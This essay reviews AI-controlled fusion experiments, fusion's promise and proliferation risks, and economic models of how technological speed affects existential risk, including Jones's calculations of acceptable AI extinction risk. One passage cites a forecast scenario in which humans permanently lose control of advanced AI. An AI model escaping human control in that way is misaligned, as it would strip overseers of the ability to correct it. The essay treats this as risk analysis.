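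They worked on DIII-D, in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. One network, trained on past experiments, estimated how likely a tear was 25 milliseconds ahead, as a number T between 0 and 1. Another adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of the particle beams that heat it. They trained this second network with the following score, where β is a measure of pressure and k is the highest value of T they would accept:

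- if T is below k, the score is β;
- otherwise, the score is k − T.

With k = 0.5, for example, a pressure of 2.3 scores 2.3 if T is 0.4, but −0.1 if T is 0.6. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure as far as it can without pushing T past k.

Under conventional control at a pressure of 2.3, one plasma tore after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. With k = 0.5, the learned controller kept a plasma going until the planned end and achieved more pressure over the whole run than a conservative conventional run at 1.7. With a less conservative setting of k = 0.7, the plasma also lasted to the end.

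The most cautious controller, with k = 0.2, failed. The predictor predicted a large instability 300 milliseconds in advance, but the beam power was already at the lowest level the operators allowed, so the controller could not reduce it further. The team had left this lower limit out of the training.

All but one of the session's earlier runs disrupted, compared with only two of the runs under learned control. One of those two disruptions followed an unrelated loss of plasma current. The comparison is encouraging but not entirely fair, because the earlier group includes runs that tore before the learned controller could take over. Seo and colleagues also report that the controller lowered the risk of tearing in 98.6% of unstable cases drawn from past experiments. However, they calculated that figure with the same predictor they used to train the controller, so it doesn't test whether the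 predictor was right. They call their work "a proof-of-concept study" and say that ITER will need controllers that work with fewer sensors and adjustments.

### Learned control and fusion in 2026

Other groups have since taken up the idea. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a controller that reached its targets on DIII-D from the first attempt. According to gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), Princeton researchers have tested a broader system, PACMAN, in five experiments on a real machine. PACMAN makes split-second decisions to meet goals that people set.

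Learned control is still mostly experimental. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise plasma shaping on the TCV tokamak but leaves routine use to future work. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network trained to guide a plasma through most of its start-up on a simulated version of China's EAST tokamak. In 1,024 tests, the network formed the required shape in 86% and held it to the end in 58%. At the highest currents, it held the shape to the end in only 28%, although the researchers suspect that many of those targets are physically impossible.

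In October 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025) describes three uses for AI: simulating the plasma, searching for the settings that produce the most energy, and moving the exhaust heat around so it does not damage any one spot on the wall. These are plans and simulations, since SPARC is not yet running. Google has a financial interest in the project. Its parent company has invested in CFS since 2021 and has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the first commercial plant, as Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* reports.

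When the partnership began, CFS expected SPARC to be fully on in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). By May 2026 it planned to start SPARC in 2027, according to a news report reprinted in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). That July its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said the machine was about 80% complete but gave no finishing date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

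Only one machine has produced net fusion energy (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, uses lasers and exists mainly to study nuclear weapons. In December 2022 it hit fuel with 2 megajoules of laser light and got about 3 megajoules out, but the lasers drew some 300 megajoules from the grid. The tokamak record is 69 megajoules, set by the Joint European Torus in Britain (Portfolio.hu, 2026, *Évtizedek óta ígérik*). That is about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, less than the electricity an average American home uses in a day.

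### What control leaves unsolved

SPARC's target is defined by Q, the power that fusion produces divided by the power that heats the plasma. Passing Q = 1 would be a scientific milestone, but a power plant needs a much higher Q. Suppose a plant heats its plasma with 50 megawatts, its heating equipment wastes 60% of the electricity it draws, and its turbines turn 40% of all the heat back into electricity. The heating then uses 125 megawatts of electricity. At Q = 1 the turbines return 40 megawatts, while at Q = 10 they return 220, leaving 95 megawatts to run the rest of the plant and to sell. A good controller can help raise Q by holding a hotter or denser plasma steady, but it cannot make the turbines or the heating equipment more efficient.

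Tritium is scarce. CFS plans a power plant called ARC that would produce 400 megawatts of net electricity from 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power, according to CFS's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Builds on Learnings from SPARC* (2026). At full power, such a plant would burn about 60 kilograms of tritium a year, but the world's civilian stock is only about 25 kilograms. The plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons strike it. No fusion machine has yet replaced all the tritium it burns.

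The same neutrons knock atoms out of place in the walls and gradually weaken them. Engineers don't yet know how long the walls of a power plant would last, because no existing facility can test materials with enough neutrons of the right energy. The cost is uncertain too. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is uranium, and fission power is still expensive because the plants cost so much to build. Mumgaard expects fusion electricity on the grid in the early 2030s, but MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) doubts that the latest records put a power plant only a few years away.

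### What success would be worth

Fusion plants would emit no carbon dioxide or soot while running. Coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, according to a common estimate based on European plants. ARC would generate about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one such plant would save nearly 90 lives and prevent over three million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions each year.

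It would take about 3,000 plants of this size to replace all the world's coal power. They would save more than 250,000 lives a year, and probably many more, since coal plants in many countries are dirtier than Europe's. They would also prevent about ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, more than a quarter of what the world emits from fossil fuels. But MindLounge cites an International Energy Agency forecast that electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, and meeting that growth alone would take more than 300 new ARCs a year.

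These figures assume that fusion replaces coal. If solar panels, wind turbines and batteries replace it first, fusion will save far fewer lives. Fusion would still be useful in places with little sun or wind, and after a supervolcanic eruption or nuclear war that darkened the sky.

### Neutrons and bombs

Fusion's clearest link to mass destruction is that its neutrons can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. If 1% of the ARC plant's neutrons did this, the plant would make nearly 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so the plant could make enough for one about every two months.

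In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton considered three ways a government might use fusion to make plutonium for weapons. It could build a secret fusion plant, secretly make plutonium in a plant that inspectors know about, or expel the inspectors and make it openly. They concluded that the risk in each case could be much lower than with fission, provided designers make the plants easy to inspect.

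A secret fusion plant would be hard to hide because it would be large and use a great deal of power. In a known plant, inspectors could look for uranium, which a pure fusion plant has no reason to contain and which gives off telltale radiation after neutrons strike it. A fission plant makes plutonium whatever its owner intends, and a large one makes around 200 kilograms a year. The most dangerous case would be a government that threw out the inspectors, since it could use a fusion plant to make a bomb's worth of plutonium within weeks. Even so, it would start with no plutonium, while a government with a fission plant may already have tonnes of spent fuel to extract it from.

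The comparison with fission applies only where fusion replaces fission. A country that would otherwise have built solar panels would gain a powerful source of neutrons. Tritium is a smaller worry. A few grams make a fission bomb more powerful, and ARC would burn about 170 grams a day, so inspectors might not notice a small theft. But the thief would need to have a fission bomb already to use the tritium this way.

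### What fusion does to existential risk

A failure of the plasma controller itself could not cause a global catastrophe. The chamber holds only a few grams of fuel, and the reaction stops when the plasma cools. The worst mistake would wreck an expensive machine and perhaps leak some tritium nearby. Unlike a protein-design program, the controller also has few other uses. So the claim that some optimisation is almost purely beneficial fits the controller well, and people who want to favour safer technologies have good reason to support work like this.

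The effect of abundant fusion power is harder to judge. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000. Fusion may not spread widely for decades, so it seems generous to assume it would remove a tenth of that risk, and even then total risk would fall by only one in 10,000. Fusion might also make wars over oil and gas less likely, although most oil is used in vehicles, which would have to run on electricity before fusion could replace it.

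Much cheaper energy could also speed up dangerous work, especially AI development, because data centres need a great deal of power. It would make little difference to someone engineering a pathogen, who needs skill far more than electricity. Mumgaard told Axios that AI can help to supply energy as well as use it. If the extra power raised Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from AI by a thousandth of its value, that would cancel the whole gain from reducing climate risk. It might not raise the estimate at all, since AI companies can buy power from other sources. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and both are small compared with the uncertainty in Ord's figures.

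The optimisers that fusion researchers use are also becoming more general. DeepMind can look for good SPARC settings with AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites computer programs and keeps the versions that score best. DeepMind has already used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its own AI models.

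## Speeding up all technology: the argument that faster is safer

Research budgets, taxes and patent laws affect many technologies at once, both dangerous and protective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if all technology arrived sooner, the risk in a given year might rise, but the chance of an existential catastrophe ever happening would usually fall.

Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a society that divides its scientists between improving consumer goods and developing safety technology. He concluded that faster growth raises risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. The first version, which he posted alone in September 2019, included the exception that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive.

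Philip Trammell, an economist who advised on the first version, later joined as co-author. Their December 2024 version uses a simpler model in which a government decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They revised it again in December 2025. Aschenbrenner has since founded an investment firm focused on AI, so he has a financial interest in AI's progress.

### Less time at each level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology brings dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines, and the hazard rate reflects the balance between them. Cumulative risk is then the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

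X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves X.

For example, suppose technology has to pass through three stages before reaching one that is almost perfectly safe.

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Risk added in 100 years | Risk added in 50 years |
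|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 0.3% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Late | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total (X) | | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chance of surviving all three | | 61% | 78% |

With faster progress, the danger would triple after 50 years instead of 100, and people living in the early stage might well blame the speed-up. But humanity has to go through the middle stage at either speed, and faster progress gets it through sooner. Even speeding up only the early stage would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 64%.

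The argument holds only if the gain from the speed-up lasts. If technology jumped ahead for a year and then fell back to its old path, humanity would spend an extra year at a more advanced level, which would raise cumulative risk if that level were more dangerous.

If cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain in the end. A permanent speed-up can sometimes change that, but a temporary one cannot. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, t, the hazard rate falls like 1/t and cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grows like t², the hazard rate falls like 1/t² and cumulative risk is finite.

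### Why standing still is fatal in the end

If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate in this model would stay where it is. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, as calculated earlier, but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 5,000. A lower rate would only postpone the catastrophe, unless it were zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The hazard rate was probably much lower then, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the past century again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

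But "in the end" can be a very long time. Ord's estimates of the risk from nuclear war and climate change add up to about 0.002% a year, and a world that faced only those two risks at that rate would last 50,000 years on average. A pause of a few decades would add very little risk in such a world. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* rejects the assumption that stagnation is safe, but adds that stagnation is not always more dangerous than progress, so the two risks have to be compared in each case.

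### Why richer people might buy more safety

Nothing in the argument so far explains why advanced technology should ever become safe. If technology has raised the hazard rate up to now, speeding it up relies on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add to their model a government that can trade consumption for safety.

In this model, A is the most that people could consume, and the government lets them consume a fraction x of it. The rest pays for safety, which includes both direct spending, such as on pandemic detection, and income lost because of bans on dangerous production. The hazard rate is

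δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where α (alpha) measures how strongly new technology raises the hazard and β (beta) how strongly sacrifices lower it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and policy stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, x falls by half and the hazard becomes 2 × ¼, or half what it was.

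The government chooses x to maximise people's expected wellbeing, discounted at a rate of its choosing. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and the future they would lose is worth less, so the government accepts each new danger. As they grow richer, another car or holiday adds little to their wellbeing, while staying alive to enjoy their wealth is worth more. The government then begins to give up consumption, and the hazard falls.

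This rise and fall is called the "existential risk Kuznets curve". It is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Economists have since found a similar pattern in some kinds of pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this curve to explain the case for speed. Faster growth may make each year more dangerous for a while, but there will be fewer such years before people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

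The hazard falls fast enough only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1. The government keeps cutting risk until the wellbeing gained from 1% more consumption equals the expected loss from the extra danger that consumption brings. That loss is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of civilisation's future.

- **γ above 1.** The value of the future approaches a ceiling, while 1% more consumption is worth less and less. The hazard people will accept shrinks with it. At γ = 1.5, it halves each time consumption quadruples, and cumulative risk is finite.
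- **γ equal to 1.** An extra 1% is always worth the same, and the value of the future rises steadily. The hazard falls only like 1/t. The years from 10 to 100 then add as much risk as those from 100 to 1,000, and so on for ever, so catastrophe is certain.
- **γ below 1.** The value of the future and the benefit of extra consumption grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero. Catastrophe is again certain, and faster growth can even bring it sooner by moving humanity out of a poorer but safer state.

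Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic studies as evidence that γ is above 1, but those studies are based on incomes people have had so far. The argument holds only if γ stays above 1 for people hundreds of times richer.

Expected growth can also make people safer before it arrives. People who expect a richer future have more to lose, so the government gives up more consumption now to protect that future. Becoming richer has much the same effect on policy as becoming more patient. Philosophers who worry about extinction usually try to persuade people to care more about the future, but here growth leads an impatient government to act as though it cared more.

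Growth also has to be fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. With the simulation's values, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time. Steady growth of 2% a year easily does so, but linear growth does not, even though technology would never stop improving.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so its 75th year is about the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set both growth and the discount rate at 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and today's hazard rate at about 0.1%. The hazard rate keeps rising for about 25 more years, peaks at a little under 0.2%, and then declines. In the simulation, humanity's chance of never suffering a human-made existential catastrophe from today onward is about 65%.

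They then let technology jump ten years ahead overnight. Humanity skips ten years with a hazard of 0.1% a year or slightly more, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011. Its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 1.1%.

The 65% figure is an illustration. The values of α and β were chosen partly to make the curve easy to read, and the result is sensitive to γ. Once the decline is well under way, the hazard halves about every 170 years at γ = 1.5, but would take more than 700 years to halve at γ = 1.1 with the other values unchanged.

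The gain from a ten-year leap suggests that stopping all technology for ten years, at a hazard of 0.1%, would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. If people could use those ten years to cut the existential risk from AI from Ord's 10% to about 9%, that would roughly offset the loss. The model doesn't include this possibility, because in it a pause freezes policy as well as technology.

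### When development itself is the danger

The argument so far concerns state risk. Transition risk depends on how fast people introduce new technologies, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress and ζ (zeta) measures how sharply the yearly hazard rises with that speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time the same advances take, so total transition risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1) if policy does not change.

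| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total transition risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | No change |
| 2 | Doubles |

When ζ = 1, running two experiments at the same time is exactly as dangerous as running them one after the other. Jones's models use this value. It also fits Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the odds of each pull. ζ might be below 1 if the same precautions covered both experiments, and above 1 if running them together left no time to learn from an accident in one before starting the other.

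Speeding up technology can be safer if the government responds to the danger. Halving the risk from two experiments in successive years might mean halving consumption for two years, but if both take place in the same year, halving consumption for that one year may be enough. Under such a policy, a brief speed-up lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ.

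That result applies only after the government has begun to give up consumption for safety, which in the simulation is still about 25 years away. Until then the limit is 1. The result also assumes that one precaution can protect against many experiments at once. That is reasonable for testing sewage to detect new diseases, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, but not for safety equipment when every laboratory must buy its own.

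A complete and permanent halt to development would be the safest course if all risk came from development, but it would be fatal if there were also some state risk. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore refer to a growth rate that minimises cumulative risk, and say that below this rate people do not have to choose between consumption and safety. The rate may be finite when faster experimentation raises transition risk, but is always above zero if there is any state risk, according to a passage from the revision quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM.

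A positive rate may still be slower than today's. Suppose ζ is 2 and policy doesn't change. At today's speed, existing technologies in world A would add 0.20 to cumulative risk, and developing new ones would add 0.05. In world B, the figures are reversed.

| Speed of all technology | Cumulative risk in world A | Cumulative risk in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Today's | 0.25 | 0.25 |
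| Twice today's | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Four times today's | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The safest speed is twice today's in world A and half today's in world B. People would have to know which world they live in to know whether to speed up. Ord's figures suggest that our world is closer to B if most of the danger from AI comes from first building it, and closer to A if most of the danger comes from living with it afterwards.

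2PM claims that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions", which is a much stronger conclusion than the passage supports. World B requires only a larger share of transition risk and a ζ well above 1, neither of which is unusual.

### Safety on its own calendar

The argument also holds only if protection speeds up along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is technology, A, multiplied by a safety factor, 1/(1 + t)², that shrinks over time regardless of technology. The factor might represent treaties, or institutions that need time to learn. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) for k below 1 and infinite otherwise.

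| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no growth) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

Faster growth can therefore reduce humanity's chance of survival to zero. In this case stagnation is the safest option, because the world keeps getting safer while technology stands still. This is the opposite of the earlier result.

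Faster technological progress probably speeds up some kinds of protection more than others. Better computers speed up both vaccine design and pathogen design, so those two may advance together. Negotiating a treaty or building trust between governments may take just as long however good the computers are.

A commenter under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also objects that risk, particularly from advanced AI, may be about to rise to a very high peak, so stopping growth might be better than continuing it. A permanent stop would still be fatal in the basic model, but a temporary one could help if people used the time to lower the peak. The commenter suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which is closer to what most people who worry about these risks are trying to do.

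*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional and study only its speed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), safety knowledge builds up separately from AI capabilities. The numbers in its scenario are based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control along the way.

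In Gan's model, slowing down adds months of state risk but also gives researchers more time. In one plan, a company puts all its computing power into safety research first, then follows the original development path up to a year late. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on monthly risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so neither the 8% nor the 65% in the other simulation is a forecast. But the two models give different results for delay mainly because only in Gan's do people use the extra time to learn.

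### When governments choose badly

Real governments may not weigh safety as the model's government does. One objection in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's forum post about the 2019 version, is credited to the researcher Carl Shulman. The objection is that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to rivals. They may do so however rich they are, so growth alone would not make them stop.

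Suppose the world consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only the benefit to its own citizens. Each would value a reduction in global risk at a twenty-fifth of its true worth. A rough calculation with the simulation's formulas suggests that they would start giving up consumption to reduce risk more than a century later than a world government would. By then the hazard would be nearly ten times its peak in the simulation, and humanity's chance of survival would be a few per cent at best, compared with 65%.

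Yet even these countries would be safer with faster growth, because they would still spend more on safety as they grew richer, and faster growth would bring that spending sooner. Weak policy alone makes the world much more dangerous, but it doesn't make slower progress safer. Slower progress would be safer only if policy failed to keep up with faster technology, as in the example with a fixed calendar, or got worse because of the speed. An arms race might make policy worse if each side cut its safety checks to stay ahead.

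Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of reaching a safer future sooner. They cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal. But a short failure could be enough if it came while people were introducing a technology with a large transition risk.

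Some readers have taken the paper as a case against restrictions. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* concludes that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all", although it accepts a role for targeted regulation. The paper does not support that conclusion, because its main result is about speeding up all technologies together, whereas AI could get far ahead of the technologies and institutions that might make it safe. Its authors also say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, growth improves safety largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

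### Doubts about the time of perils

Thorstad doubts that humanity will ever be safe. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper "High Risk, Low Reward", the time of perils hypothesis requires a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries, followed by a risk below 1% a century. He finds three arguments for it unconvincing. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, an argument he says nobody has stated precisely.

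Another is the Kuznets curve. Thorstad objected that the early model tied risk to how much people consume, whereas the dangers people fear most come from new technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, one of a series of forum posts on the early model, partly defends tying risk to consumption, on the grounds that knowing how to build a weapon does no direct harm until somebody builds it. The post also considers what would change if risk depended on the rate of technological change, which the later paper addresses using ζ.

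*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, written with advice from Trammell, concluded that some common objections to the early model were weak but others strong, and that readers should not change their views much because of the model. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected that population growth, though prominent in the model, hardly mattered. The commenter thought the optimistic result came from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly.

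Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model answers Thorstad's criticism. It does make technology itself dangerous, since α is above zero. But its optimism now depends on β being larger than α, so that people can always lower the hazard by spending the gains from new technology on safety. If β were smaller than α, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink towards nothing. Exploring what follows from this assumption is reasonable, but the assumption is close to the point Thorstad doubts. If a few people could make a pandemic at home, for example, it is unclear that any amount of money would buy enough protection.

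The simulation would meet Thorstad's definition, since the hazard falls below 1% a century within about 700 years of its peak. But to achieve this, people a century after the peak would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. They would still grow richer, by about 0.8% a year in the long run, because technology would improve faster than they gave up its benefits.

Spending today is far below that level. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or about $1 in every $850,000 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this is probably a great underestimate, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. They add that people spent nothing 300 years ago, since hardly anyone had thought of a human-made existential catastrophe. Spending has risen since then, but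 this gives little reason to expect a society that devotes most of its potential income to safety.

### Whether progress also brings the end forward

Most arguments about risk are about whether a catastrophe will happen. In his 2024 essay "On the Value of Advancing Progress", Ord also asked when humanity's history will end, and whether speeding up progress would change that date.

Suppose a year of life today is worth 1, and a year at the end of a long future, when people are much better off, is worth 10. If all progress moves forward by a year, history skips a year at today's level. If something unrelated to technology, such as the ageing of the Sun, sets the end date, humanity gains an extra year at the highest level, for a net gain of 9. If humanity's own technology causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses the skipped year, worth 1, without gaining an extra one.

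This matters most when ζ is 1, because speed then leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged but makes any catastrophe come sooner. Whether speeding up is worthwhile in that case depends on how likely humanity is to survive its own technology. Moving everything forward by a year produces an average gain of 5.5 if the chance of survival is 65%, and an average loss of 0.5 if it is 5%. The break-even chance is 10%.

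These figures depend on the invented value of 10 for a late year, and a richer future would make the gamble more attractive. Ord concluded that people know too little about how progress affects the end of humanity to be confident that speeding everything up is good. He suggested studying that connection, or trying to change which kinds of progress come first.

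## Faster growth against extinction risk: how much danger a planner should accept

Speeding up all technology brings the same dangers sooner. A society might also be able to use AI for a while and then stop, or never start. In "The A.I. Dilemma", Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify for a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone and can enforce it.

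### A rule for when to stop

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g while it runs, but each year of use carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times today's level and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The survivors keep that level of consumption for ever.

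Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the planner runs the AI for one more year, people gain a fraction g of a year's consumption in every future year. They also lose each of those years with probability δ, which costs δ × v. The planner should therefore continue while δ × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g ÷ δ.

The same rule follows from calculus. The planner chooses T to maximise e^(−δT) × u(c), where c is consumption and u(c) is the wellbeing it brings in a year. At the best T, g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule, g ÷ δ = v, because v is u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

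In this model, neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects where the planner stops, because each multiplies the gain and the loss equally. A planner who cares about the next million years therefore stops at the same point as one who cares mainly about the next fifty.

If growth is 10% a year and extinction risk is 1% a year, the planner stops when v reaches 10. For an average American, v is now about 6. It rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and life becomes more enjoyable.

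How fast v rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. With γ = 1, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (counting today's consumption as 1). It reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, v is 1 less than 7 times consumption, so it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. These results match those Jones reports.

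| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of running AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner doesn't switch the AI on at any of these values of γ. With γ = 1, doubling the yearly risk cuts the time the planner runs the AI from 40 years to zero.

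Jones says he made up both risk figures. With γ = 1, a planner who thought 1% and 2% equally likely would run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept a total risk of about 11%.

The results also depend on the starting value of v. The value of 6 is based on yearly consumption of about $40,000, but Jones uses $56,000 in later work, which would lower v to about 4.5. With γ = 1 and a 1% yearly risk, the planner would then run the AI for 55 years and accept a 42% chance of extinction. Even at a 2% yearly risk, the planner would run it for five years.

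Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ = 2, v is only 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At a yearly risk of 2%, that person would want to run the AI for about five years, while the average American would not want to run it at all. They can't both get what they want, because running the AI would expose both of them to the risk of extinction.

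The model also leaves out growth without AI, so the planner must choose between AI and permanent stagnation, and cannot make AI safer first. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and says that calculations like his apply to whatever risk remains. *The AI Dilemma*, an online post that extends his model, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code for the pause results, and said that pausing was worthwhile in some cases once the error was corrected.

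### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. The planner now faces the whole risk on the day the AI is switched on. The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with AI. If AI made the future twice as valuable, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
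|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because wellbeing is already near its ceiling. Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk much more. In the model, 1% of people die each year, and the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year after allowing for births. The weight on the future therefore falls by 2% a year, so a constant benefit is worth 50 times its yearly value. If AI halves the death rate, the weight falls by 1.5% a year and the same benefit is worth about 67 times its yearly value. A 25% chance of losing it all brings the expected value back to 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%.

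Jones finds that a more patient planner accepts less extinction risk if AI brings only wealth. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a patient planner gives more weight to the future generations who would live longer.

The 91% figure comes partly from an extreme choice of numbers. The weight on the future falls by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. Jones also holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. He therefore gives a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan. In that case, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of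 up to 50%.

All these results assume that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved it thirty years later anyway, Jones's formulas give an acceptable risk of about 15% at γ = 2, instead of 29%. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people think the first is worse, so they would accept less risk.

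### Russian roulette

The idea behind the stopping rule predates the current worry about AI. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2010) compared economic growth to Russian roulette. Most new ideas make people richer, but there is a tiny chance that one will kill a great many people. He asked whether a society should at some point decide it is rich enough and stop pursuing growth.

In his simple version, each generation chooses how fast to grow, and faster growth brings a higher chance of death. If γ is below 1, people never stop pursuing growth. In one example, consumption rises fivefold every generation, and each generation accepts a risk of death of about 33%. If that risk is of extinction, humanity is certain to die out eventually.

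If γ is 1 or more, life becomes increasingly valuable relative to consumption, so growth slows to zero and the danger disappears with it. A more detailed version divides scientists between ideas for consumer goods and ideas that save lives. Growth then slows but doesn't stop, falling from 4% to 1% a year in one example. The published version, *Life and Growth* (2016), still concludes that the best growth rate may be far below what is possible, and sometimes zero.

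In the simple model, stopping growth is safe because growth is the only source of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree that stopping is safe, since a society that stops advancing still has to live with the dangerous technologies it already has. If AI could reduce the danger from those technologies, that would be another reason to accept some risk from AI.

### Paying for safety instead

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI whatever a planner thinks, and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

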